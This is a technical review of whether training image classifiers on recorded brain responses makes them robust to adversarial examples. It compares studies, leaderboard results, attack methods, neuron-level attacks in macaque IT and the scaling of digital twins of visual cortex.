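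RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if anyone has found one. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
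| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Current leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The leader is a 2024 network adversarially trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. MeanSparse adds an operation to that network and appears to beat it under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation removes the advantage. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) nevertheless calls MeanSparse the most robust network because he ranks by AutoAttack results.

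The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its response jumps whenever the set of winners changes. More than half of its apparent robustness disappeared after the evaluators added a restart to one of the PGD attacks and 30 restarts to Square Attack. An adaptive attack on a different network with the same mechanism reduced that network's accuracy to 0.16%.

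Adversarial training also has drawbacks. Bunzel compared 96 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture and found that the defended networks averaged 7.6 percentage points lower accuracy on clean pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly with model size and doesn't transfer to other kinds of attack.

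The leaderboard also includes defences that shape a network's internal representations. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* and *ClusTR* both train a network to keep the features of different classes apart, and they score 0.28% and 0.00%. These scores cast some doubt on Shao and colleagues' explanation that compact, separable categories make their brain-guided networks robust, since such categories don't guarantee robustness at this budget. The explanation could still hold at smaller budgets, where the brain-guided networks showed their gains.

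A regularizer can work at 8/255, though. A network trained with a penalty on the curvature of its loss scores 38.50%. That penalty directly affects how the loss changes around each picture, while neural regularization can affect this only indirectly.

### What the neural-regularization studies tested

| Study | Attacks | Budget | Pictures | Adapted to the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2019), mouse V1 | PGD, gradient-based boundary attack, several others | None: search for the smallest change that works | Grayscale CIFAR-10 | Settings tuned, but no new attack for the method |
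| Attias and colleagues, mouse V1 and pixels | Boundary Attack, transferred FGSM, SimBA | Smallest change, or a range of budgets | Mainly CIFAR-10 | No |
| Pirlot and colleagues, macaque V1 | FGSM | Raised until no network could recognize the pictures | CIFAR-100 | No |
| Guo and colleagues, human EEG | PGD, Carlini–Wagner | L2 up to 1, and a range of L∞ budgets | Photographs of 1,654 kinds of object | No |
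| Shao and colleagues, human fMRI | PGD, FGSM, AutoAttack, DeepFool, transferred PGD | L∞ up to 7/255 in the 2026 tests | 50 ImageNet classes, CIFAR-100 | No |
| Federer and colleagues, macaque V1 | None | – | CIFAR-100 | – |
| Safarani and colleagues, macaque V1 | None | – | Tiny ImageNet | – |
| Jain and colleagues, macaque V1, V4 and IT | None | – | CIFAR-100 | – |

Guo and colleagues say Federer's team tested against white-box adversarial noise, but Pirlot and colleagues write that the team's study didn't explore adversarial attacks. Safarani and colleagues didn't attack their networks. In 2023, Li and colleagues did attack a network co-trained on macaque V1 responses.

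Pirlot and colleagues' result is the least secure in the table because it rests entirely on FGSM, which Guo and colleagues describe as prone to gradient masking. The regularized networks lost their advantage as the attack grew stronger, as expected once the pictures become unrecognizable, but this doesn't show that the advantage at lower strengths would survive PGD.

Guo and colleagues used better attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a small change that puts a wrong class ahead. It does this by minimizing a weighted sum of the change's size and the correct class's lead. Guo and colleagues call an L2 budget of 1 a high attack strength, but if their images had the usual 150,528 values, spreading this budget evenly would change each value by only about 0.66/255.

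Shao and colleagues' fMRI-guided networks are the only ones in the table tested with AutoAttack, and the brain areas ranked in much the same order as under PGD, which counts against masking. The guided networks had smaller loss gradients than ordinary ones, which can mean either that they are more stable or that their scores have saturated, as in the example above. AutoAttack includes a loss that ignores the scale of the scores and an attack that needs no gradients, so saturation alone shouldn't preserve the whole order. However, these networks can't be placed on the leaderboard, because the curves give only relative accuracy, on 50 classes.

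The lack of adaptive attacks is less serious here than it was for the defences that failed in 2018. Researchers remove the readout or neural head after training, which leaves an ordinary network with no random or non-differentiable step. PGD follows that network's gradients, so if the network relies on coarse detail, the attack will shift its perturbations to coarse detail without modification. An adaptive test could still add many restarts, a scale-free loss and perturbations transferred from a second network trained on the same brain data.

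The small budgets keep accuracy high enough to compare networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without a specific defence below 10% accuracy, and it relies on FGSM and PGD partly for that reason. If every network scores near zero, the test can't show that one brain area helps more than another. Small budgets are therefore reasonable for studying the brain, but results from them are weak evidence of whether a network would be safe to use against a determined attacker.

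### The mouse result on the usual scale

Li and colleagues report their L∞ medians for pixel values from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 255 puts them on the scale of the leaderboard:

- 0.0025 for the ordinary network is 0.64/255.
- 0.0034 for the mouse-regularized network is 0.87/255.
- 0.029 for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network is 7.4/255.

Neural regularization closed about 3% of the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. The leaderboard allows an attacker to make changes more than nine times as large as those that fool the mouse-regularized network on half of the pictures.

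The median alone doesn't determine accuracy at 8/255, because a few pictures might be much harder to attack than the rest. For a rough estimate, suppose that accuracy halves each time the budget grows by one median, $d$:

$$A(\epsilon) \approx 2^{-\epsilon/d}$$

At 8/255, this gives an estimated accuracy of 0.02% for the ordinary network, 0.2% for the mouse-regularized one and 47% for the adversarially trained one. The estimate for the adversarially trained network is close to its measured accuracy of 44% to 46%, but this is a weak check because 8/255 is so near that network's median. The true accuracy of the mouse-regularized network could easily be several times higher or lower than 0.2%, but it would still be close to zero for practical purposes.

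At 1/255, the same formula gives 34% for the ordinary network and 45% for the mouse-regularized one. An 11-point gain is worth explaining, but it exists only over a narrow range of very small budgets.

### Is the mouse result gradient masking?

Li and colleagues' argument against masking, based on the L0 norm, is weak because their figure caption contradicts it. Other features of the experiment are more convincing evidence against masking.

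The main attack is the boundary attack, which starts far from the original picture, so a flat loss near that picture can't stop it. It also doesn't use the classification loss, so saturated probabilities don't keep it from finding a direction to move in. The mouse-regularized network remained the most robust however long the attacks ran. In the later tests, Li and colleagues ran every attack five times at each setting and kept the smallest perturbation found for each picture. The regularized network also did better on random noise, which involves no gradients.

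Attias and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Their mouse-regularized network was more robust to the original Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. This would be good evidence against gradient masking if they had run the attack for long, but they used 50 steps in most experiments and 10,000 when they analysed the frequencies in the perturbations. The attack begins with a large perturbation and gradually shrinks it, so 50 steps is very few. The size of the perturbation left after 50 steps may depend as much on how quickly the attack progresses as on how close the nearest misclassified image is.

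SimBA, the query-based attack that neither the mouse-derived nor the pixel-based regularizer resisted, is very simple:

1. It picks a random direction, which can be a single pixel or a wave pattern.
2. It adds a small amount of that direction to the picture and asks the network for its confidence in the correct class.
3. If the confidence falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the opposite direction, then moves on to another one.

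The lack of protection against SimBA is a warning sign of gradient masking, which typically produces a gain against gradient attacks that disappears against attacks that don't use gradients. But it doesn't prove masking, because SimBA usually needs larger perturbations than a good white-box attack, and two networks can fail equally under large changes even if one resists the smallest changes better. Changes to single pixels also contain both coarse and fine waves, so a network that has become less sensitive only to fine detail may gain little protection. The SimBA result does show that the benefit depends on the attacker's method, which limits its value as a defence.

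Machiraju and colleagues, who were not part of the original team, ran the most useful check. They attacked the mouse-regularized network and three other biologically inspired networks with Auto-PGD at L∞ budgets of 0.25, 1, 4 and 8/255. They also used Athalye and colleagues' techniques to break many of the networks' apparent defences, and measured robust accuracies at least 3% lower than the networks' creators had reported.

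Machiraju and colleagues found that, at the small budgets, the biologically inspired networks did far better than ordinary ones and in some cases matched or beat adversarially trained ones. At 4/255 and 8/255, they fell behind the adversarially trained networks. These results describe all four biologically inspired networks together, and the mouse network probably wasn't among the best at 1/255, because Li and colleagues' attacks had already fooled it on half of the pictures at 0.87/255. Still, the retest supports the same conclusion as the original data, that the gain is probably real but too small to matter at standard budgets.

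### Building V1 into the network

Another of the four networks, VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses knowledge of V1 but no neural loss term. Its first stage is a fixed bank of Gabor filters, striped patches with different orientations and spatial frequencies that imitate the preferences of V1 neurons. This stage adds random noise to its outputs, loosely as real neurons do, and passes them to a standard network that learns to classify.

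Tests of VOneNet have to account for its random noise, or they would overstate its robustness. If the attacker computes the gradient only once per step, part of the gradient reflects that particular draw of noise, and the attack steps partly in random directions. Averaging the gradient over many draws recovers the direction that increases the classifier's error. Athalye and colleagues had studied this problem.

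In Machiraju and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, VOneNet followed the general pattern, improving robustness at small attack budgets but losing to adversarial training at larger ones. They also report that it beat its baseline on common corruptions, but the average accuracies were 38.20% and 38.11%, which is effectively a tie. VOneNet gained 13 points on pixelated pictures but lost 13 on fog and 8 on reduced contrast. The network adversarially trained at 4/255 averaged only 31.08%, so VOneNet has an advantage over it on common corruptions.

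The mouse-regularized network doesn't share that advantage. In Machiraju and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with common corruptions, it averaged 70.6%, while the same architecture averaged 80.0% after adversarial training at 4/255 and 74.8% after training at 8/255. It beat the 4/255 network on only two of the 15 corruptions, fog and reduced contrast. For this network, the results contradict the claim in their abstract that biologically inspired networks beat adversarially trained ones on common corruptions.

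### Combining brain data with adversarial training

Li and colleagues suggested that combining neural regularization with adversarial training could give a stronger defence than either alone. They noted that adversarial training tends to protect mainly against attacks measured in the norm used for training, and sometimes leaves a network more vulnerable in other norms than an undefended one. Their own method had helped in several norms. Their evidence for this weakness in adversarial training came from a study of handwritten digits, and the weakness may be less severe for photographs.

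None of the studies in the table combined neural training with adversarial training, although this would be easy to set up, since the neural term can use clean pictures while the classification term uses attacked ones. Mouse V1 data may not add much, because adversarially trained networks already rely more on coarse detail, which is the most likely source of the mouse network's gain. Each method also lowered accuracy on foggy and low-contrast pictures compared with ordinary training, and using both might lower it further.

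Later visual areas are better candidates than V1. Human TO gave more protection than V1, and Jain and colleagues' alignment with V1, V4 and IT improved accuracy on fog and contrast changes, where adversarial training does badly. A fair test would be to train three networks adversarially at 8/255 and run AutoAttack on all three. One network would have TO targets, one would have targets from an untrained predictor, and one would have no extra term. Even a gain of one or two points over both controls would show that the brain data provide something adversarial training doesn't.

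## Whether brain-like and robust are the same thing

Neural regularization relies on the assumptions that small perturbations to an image hardly change how the visual cortex represents it, and that a network with similar representations will be just as stable. People seem hard to fool with barely visible changes, but their neurons' responses could be much less stable than their perception.

### Attacking neurons in macaque IT

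To find out, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, ran adversarial attacks on a monkey's IT cortex. (This is a different Guo from the one who led the work with scalp recordings. The team included DiCarlo, Dapello and Mądry.) They recorded from 21 sites, each of which picks up the spikes of neurons near one electrode. They defined a site's sensitivity as the largest change in its response that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over pictures and divided by how much the site's response normally varies:

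$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \leq \epsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to picture $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to clean pictures. If the standard deviation is 40 spikes per second and the worst perturbation shifts the response by 20, the sensitivity is 0.5. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ lets us compare a recording site with a unit in an artificial network.

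An attacker can't compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so Guo and colleagues attacked a network that stood in for it and improved this network over six days of recording:

1. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet50 and a readout with random weights that predicted the response of each site. They used PGD to find perturbations that would raise or lower each prediction, and kept whichever had the larger effect.
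2. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures for 100 milliseconds each and counted the spikes. A picture and its perturbed copy appeared 25 minutes apart on average, so the site's adaptation to the picture is unlikely to explain the difference in response.
3. They retrained the whole network on the new responses, and repeated the process the next day with new pictures.

With an L2 budget of 1, the perturbations on the sixth day changed the responses 2.7 times as much as those on the second day.

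Noise could have inflated these results, because a site's response varies even when the picture stays the same. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's network had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random fluctuations then cancel out on average, and any wrong prediction makes the site look more stable than it is.

The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the last layer before the classification output of an ordinary ResNet50. But the corresponding units of two networks adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites, even though the comparison favoured the brain. The attacks on the artificial networks used their exact gradients and 100 random starts, while the attacks on IT relied on an imperfect stand-in, so the sites' true sensitivity can only be higher than measured.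 Guo and colleagues conclude that units in adversarially trained networks are already at least as robust as these neurons.

Small perturbations could also override a site's preference for a category. Across 17 sites, an average L2 budget of 4.0 made pictures from a site's least preferred category (dogs, for one site) evoke as strong a response as pictures from its most preferred one. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, that budget changes each colour value by about 2.6 on a scale of 0 to 255. At a budget of 10, the perturbed pictures evoked 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, and usually still didn't look like that category.

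These results make it doubtful that copying the responses of IT neurons could make a network more robust than adversarial training does. They don't count against smaller gains, since an ordinary network would become about ten times less sensitive if its units were as stable as the IT sites. The evidence comes from 21 sites in one animal, though all of them were vulnerable.

### Fragile neurons and stable perception

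Guo and colleagues describe an apparent paradox in which primate vision seems robust but its neurons are not. They suggest that monkeys may be easier to fool than people assume, or that the rest of the IT population or a later brain area corrects the errors. Their experiment can't be used to test these explanations against each other, because the monkey only had to keep its gaze steady and never reported what it saw.

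Fifty people took a test of whether the perturbations were visible. They viewed pairs of pictures in quick succession and judged whether the two were identical. At an L2 budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They were right 97.4% of the time on occasional pairs of obviously different pictures, so they were paying attention. Perturbations that measurably changed a monkey's IT responses were therefore practically invisible to people. But each perturbation was tailored to a single site in one monkey, and it may have had little effect on human neurons.

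Earlier attacks on perception used much larger changes. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment that used an L∞ budget of 32/255, or an L2 norm of about 49, to fool people who saw pictures only briefly. Nobody has run an equally thorough search for small perturbations that change what a person or monkey reports seeing.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. They argue that the results seem paradoxical only if a few IT neurons signal each category. If the category depends on a pattern across many neurons, an attacker can drive one neuron far from its usual response without changing what the animal sees. They add that robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

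Suppose a later area averages 100 neurons whose responses vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.1. If an attack shifts only one neuron's response, by 1, the average moves by 0.01, a tenth of its standard deviation. Now suppose no attack can shift any neuron's response by more than 0.1, but one attack can shift all 100 by that much in the same direction. The average then moves by 0.1, a full standard deviation. An attack can therefore move the average ten times as far in the second case, even though each neuron is ten times as stable.

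Lonnqvist and colleagues are right that results for single sites don't tell us whether perception is robust, but they assume that the monkey was not fooled, which the experiment did not measure. Their argument also raises a problem for neural regularization. If the cortex is robust because of the way it combines the activity of many neurons, recordings from a small sample may miss what makes it robust. They make a similar point about using such recordings to judge how brain-like a network is, and they call for larger recordings and more behavioural tests. Small samples may be less of a problem for human fMRI because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, though pooling also hides the pattern among them.

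### Accurate predictions that are easy to disturb

A network can also predict brain responses well without being stable. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) compared a range of networks with readouts fitted to brain data. The networks predicted the responses about equally well, but changes to the images too small for people to notice could easily change the predictions.

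This matters for neural regularization because several of the experiments used such predictive models to supply the training targets. A model can accurately predict brain responses to clean pictures and still react to tiny perturbations in ways no brain would. A classifier that learned to match the model's outputs exactly on every possible picture would be fragile in the same way. In practice, the classifier learns from the model's outputs only for clean pictures, so it won't necessarily inherit the fragility.

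### Brain scores across 144 networks

If being more brain-like generally made networks more robust, existing networks that are more brain-like should also tend to be more robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested this on 144 image classifiers, including ordinary convolutional networks, newer architectures and adversarially trained ones. It used scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library for comparing vision models with brains. Neural benchmarks compare a network with recordings from V1, V2, V4 or IT, and behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure accuracy on tasks such as recognizing distorted pictures.

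They then measured accuracy under AutoAttack at three small L∞ budgets. The table gives the share of the variation in that accuracy that each average score explains:

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the three relationships was statistically significant at an attack strength of 1/255, so a network's average similarity to the brain is almost no help in predicting how well it will resist even a fairly weak attack.

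Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. At the smaller budgets, the neural benchmarks most closely related to robustness were those for V4 and IT. At 1/255, the best neural benchmark used the responses of V2 neurons to natural-looking textures. The best engineering benchmarks at 1/255 measured whether a network follows shape when shape and texture conflict. Like people, robust networks also tended to be worse at recognizing objects whose overall shape had been disrupted. Hoak and colleagues conclude that robust networks rely more on shape and process texture more like people do. This fits the fMRI-guided networks' greater reliance on shape.

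They call these benchmarks strong predictors, but the colour scale on their chart of correlations runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 would account for 16% of the variation. They also computed 315 correlations, one for each of 105 benchmarks at three budgets. If none of the relationships were real, about 16 would still pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. The shape and texture results are more believable than an isolated correlation because several related benchmarks support the same conclusion.

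The choice of networks may also have weakened the overall relationship. Hoak and colleagues removed seven networks with VOneNet's hand-built V1 stage because AutoAttack didn't work properly on them, and they suggest that earlier tests had overestimated these networks' robustness. Removing them was a sensible precaution, but it excluded some of the networks that engineers had deliberately made more brain-like. Machiraju's retest had found that networks of this kind do have some real robustness to small perturbations.

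### What a weak correlation can hide

A survey like this can't tell anyone what would happen if they made a particular network more brain-like. Write a network's robustness as $R = aB + U$, where $B$ is its brain score, $a$ is the effect of raising that score, and $U$ stands for everything else that affects robustness. The slope of a line fitted across many networks is then

$$b = a + \frac{\text{Cov}(B, U)}{\text{Var}(B)}$$

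Suppose that raising any network's brain score by 0.1 would add five percentage points of accuracy under attack. If networks with scores 0.1 higher also tend to be five points less robust for other reasons, such as architecture, the fitted line would be flat. Even without this bias, a five-point effect would be hard to detect in the survey, where accuracy under the weakest attack varied by around 60 points between networks.

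In the survey, benchmarks based on fMRI had some of the most negative correlations with robustness. Yet Shao and colleagues made networks more robust by training them on fMRI responses, as Dapello and colleagues had with recordings from macaque IT. These experiments are much more relevant than the survey to someone deciding whether to use neural regularization, because they measured the effect of changing a given network's training. But they don't prove that greater similarity to the brain caused the gain, since the extra loss term also changes other things.

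Positive correlations have the same problem. The most robust networks in the survey had similar profiles of benchmark scores, which Hoak and colleagues take as evidence that certain kinds of alignment lead to robustness. But adversarial training could have produced both the robustness and the shared profile. If so, raising a network's scores on those benchmarks another way might not make it harder to attack.

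Brain scores also do a poor job of distinguishing between networks. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people watching short videos. In most brain regions, several very different networks effectively tied for the highest score. On one common measure, how well a linear readout predicts the responses, the best networks matched or exceeded the agreement between one person's brain and another's. If the score barely separates the networks, it can't correlate strongly with their robustness, however closely being brain-like and being robust are actually related.

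Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test. Each region of the visual cortex resembles some other regions more than others, and this pattern is very similar from person to person. A network layer that truly matched a region should resemble each of the other regions as much as that region does. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test. A neural loss term that improves the match with one region may therefore leave a network far from brain-like by this standard.

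### Does robustness make a network more brain-like?

If robust networks and the cortex processed images the same way, adversarial training should make a network more brain-like without any brain data. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, found some support for this. They used linear regression to predict the responses of V4 neurons in three macaques from the layers of 38 networks. They fitted the regression on pictures of objects against natural backgrounds, then tested it on other such pictures and on synthetic patterns with no recognizable objects.

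Networks that were more accurate under PGD attacks also predicted V4 responses to the naturalistic pictures better, a relationship that came mainly from accuracy at small attack budgets. There was no significant relationship for the synthetic patterns, although the five networks that best predicted responses to them had all been adversarially trained. Accuracy on clean, corrupted or unusual pictures did not predict the match with V4 for either the naturalistic pictures or the synthetic patterns.

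About a third of the 38 networks were adversarially trained versions of a single architecture, ResNet50, so the correlation rests on fewer than 38 independent cases. But those versions also provide better evidence than the correlation does, because most of them differed mainly in the size of the perturbations used in training. Training with moderate perturbations made ResNet50 match V4 better, and training with larger ones undid some of that improvement.

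Guo and colleagues saw something similar when they chose the network to stand in for IT. Among ResNet50s trained at different L2 budgets, the one trained at a budget of 2 scored best on CKA, linear prediction of responses, and how well attacks on the network carried over to the monkey. For earlier visual areas, *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) reports that an AlexNet adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3 was one of the two best models of the V2 neurons that behave most like V1 neurons.

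*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, by Qian, Geisler and Wei, reports the opposite result. Decision variable correlation measures how well two observers agree about, for example, which dogs look most like cats. They may disagree about this even if both classify 90% of pictures correctly. For each pair of categories, the researchers reduced each observer's representation to 25 dimensions and found the direction that best separated the two categories. A picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, a score for how strongly the representation favours one category over the other. The researchers then correlated the two observers' scores across pictures of the same category.

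Noise lowers such a correlation, so they split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and corrected for how well the halves agreed:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the typical correlation between half of one observer's data and half of the other's, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the typical correlation between the two halves of the same observer's data. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

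The recordings covered 3,200 pictures in eight categories, with 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each of two macaques.

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. Qian and colleagues also found that ordinary networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet agreed less with the monkeys (correlation −0.70), and data from a third monkey confirmed this trend. They acknowledge that they had data from few animals and neurons, and that the objects may have meant little to a monkey that was only looking at them.

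These results can be reconciled with those of Ren and Bashivan. Linear regression can pick out V4-like features anywhere in a network, even if the classifier hardly uses them. Qian and colleagues looked only at the directions that separate categories in the last layer before the output. A robust network could therefore contain more V4-like features and still combine them into decisions in its own way. The size of the training perturbations may also matter. Ren and Bashivan found that the match with V4 declined when these were large, and at least some of the nine robust networks were trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows an L2 norm of about 6 on a standard ImageNet picture.

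### Robust networks and human categories

Robust networks also differ from people in how they classify images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They assigned two of the networks different categories, such as lion and race car, and searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that each network would confidently put in its assigned category. The search didn't use gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. It produced 1,008 pictures, and ten people chose between the two categories for each one.

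Each network matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to target it. The majority choice of the other participants matched those same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed about a picture, the networks did no better than chance.

The near-chance result is partly built into the design. The two networks being compared always disagree, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks has to be 50%. It is still informative that no network stood out, because Reznik and colleagues showed by simulation that a network with human-like categories would have scored about 86%, lowering the others' scores.

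Their test of 17 other robust networks doesn't have this limitation, because those networks weren't used to make the pictures. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more accurate under PGD did not tend to agree more closely with people.

The study didn't include ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the classifiers any closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small pictures which suggests that it does. In that work's comparisons between an ordinary network and a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one.

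They attribute the remaining gap to the objective of adversarial training, which requires the label to stay the same within a small distance of each training picture but gives no direct guidance about where the boundaries between categories should be in the much larger space between pictures. Brain responses contain some information about that space, because they show which pictures evoke similar activity in the cortex. Training on them might therefore do more to make a robust network's categories human-like than to make the network harder to attack. Dapello and colleagues' IT-aligned network made errors more similar to people's, which is an early sign that this could work.

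## Whether brain-derived targets could scale to modern AI systems

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that recordings from sensory areas of the brain could help make future AI systems safer. Their roadmap covers many ways neuroscience might contribute to AI safety, starting with perception, because a system that acts on its own will meet attackers and situations its training didn't cover. They propose recording from many more neurons, fitting digital twins that predict the neurons' responses, and using the twins to train more robust networks. A twin can predict the response to any picture, so it could supply as many training targets as a large model needs.

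Brain-derived targets can scale to modern AI systems only if more recordings produce better twins, the twins' predictions preserve whatever makes vision robust, and large models benefit from learning those predictions. There is good evidence for the first condition, but much less for the other two. Even if all three hold, the targets would solve only part of the problem. Mineault and colleagues point out that attackers can also fool language models and Go-playing programs, and targets from visual cortex would probably do little to protect those systems.

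### How much recording a digital twin needs

Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies to estimate how a twin's accuracy grows with recording time. They measured accuracy as the share of a neuron's picture-dependent variance that the twin predicts. They fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(a \log t + c), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $t$ is the recording time, and $a$ and $c$ are constants for each brain area. On this curve, if ten times as much recording raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, the next tenfold increase raises it only to 94%.

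They project that reaching 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. Safarani and colleagues showed pictures for about half an hour per session, in about 1,000 trials of 1.8 seconds each. A session with current electrodes lasts 3 to 4 hours at most, so reaching 80% in V4 would probably require recording from the same neurons over several days.

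Mineault and colleagues warn that the ten studies used different pictures and processed their data differently. The test pictures also generally resembled the training pictures, so these projections are a best case. This is a serious limitation for robustness research, which concerns pictures unlike those in training.

Recording time for a single neuron is also only part of what a twin needs. A twin consists of a core, which computes features that all the neurons share, and a readout for each neuron. Mineault and colleagues' fuller formula is

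$$\text{accuracy} = R^2_{\text{core}} \; \sigma\big(a \log t + b \log R^2_{\text{core}} + c\big)$$

where $R^2_{\text{core}}$ is the largest share of the variance that any readout could predict from the core's features. If that share is 70%, recording from a neuron forever won't take its accuracy above 70%. Researchers can improve the core by pooling neurons from many animals, but this is slow. In data from mouse V1, the slope for the core was 0.15, compared with 1.13 for the readout. An improvement that takes twice as much data in the readout would therefore take about 185 times as much in the core.

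A good core can reduce the amount of recording needed from a new animal. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) presented a digital twin of mouse visual cortex whose core learned from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. According to Mineault and colleagues, the twin needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

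### Most of the new data come from mice

The largest sets of brain recordings are now much bigger than those used in the robustness experiments. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes mouse V1 recordings made with six to ten times as many pictures as the 2019 mouse study used. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) brings together recordings from 73 mice over 323 sessions.

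| Recordings | Neurons or recording sites | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2019), mouse V1 | About 8,000 in each of eight scans | 5,100 |
| Pirlot and colleagues, macaque V1 | About 100 in each of ten sessions | 956 |
| Safarani and colleagues, macaque V1 | 458 | 24,075 |
| Dapello and colleagues, macaque IT | 188 | 2,880 |
| Jain and colleagues, macaque V4 and IT | 88 and 168 | 3,200 |
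| *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, mouse V1 | 29,608 | 32,440 to 52,868 |
| Willeke and colleagues, mouse visual cortex | More than 2.3 million | Photographs, films and artificial patterns |

Willeke and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 300 million parameters on their recordings. Adding parameters beyond 80 million helped little, while adding recording sessions kept improving the predictions. They conclude that data, rather than computing power, now limits such models. But the improvements are modest for the amount of data added. For a 5-million-parameter model that forecast activity from a film and the neurons' recent responses, training on 40 times as many sessions raised the correlation between predicted and recorded activity from 0.25 to 0.32. Noise keeps the highest possible correlation well below 1. About 60,000 neurons from eight mice were enough to train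 a strong model.

These recordings are the wrong ones for the purpose, because targets computed from pixels can match the kind of robustness gained from mouse V1. The more promising results come from later areas in primates, where the datasets are still tiny. The gap in dataset size between mice and primates may widen. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 1.6 years with imaging, the usual method in mice, but only every 5.2 years with electrodes, which all the macaque studies in the table used. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 5 years with imaging and 17 with electrodes.

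It also isn't known how much robustness would improve with more data. Nobody appears to have plotted a classifier's robustness against the number of neurons or pictures recorded. Safarani and colleagues varied how often the network trained on the same recordings, although Jain and colleagues describe the results as a steady increase in robustness with more neural data. In the mouse study, targets from one scan worked about as well as targets from eight, which suggests that the gains from more data may diminish early, at least for V1.

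A useful experiment would be to fit digital twins to a tenth, a third and all of a large recording, then train otherwise identical classifiers on each twin's predictions. Willeke and colleagues have enough data to do this for the mouse. If the classifiers' robustness levelled off long before the twins' accuracy did, larger recordings would not be worth collecting for this purpose.

### What a twin adds to the recordings

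A digital twin is a network trained on recorded brain responses to predict new ones. It can label millions of pictures with its predictions, but all the labels depend on the same recordings and the assumptions built into the network. More labels help the classifier copy the twin more exactly, including its mistakes. Even so, Safarani and colleagues, who trained their classifier on predicted responses, hope that reusing such models will reduce the need for animal experiments.

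A twin can predict brain responses accurately without working the way the brain does. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the internal activity of Wang and colleagues' model and found that it predicts mouse responses reasonably well but processes visual input differently from the mouse. The paper calls the model only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics.

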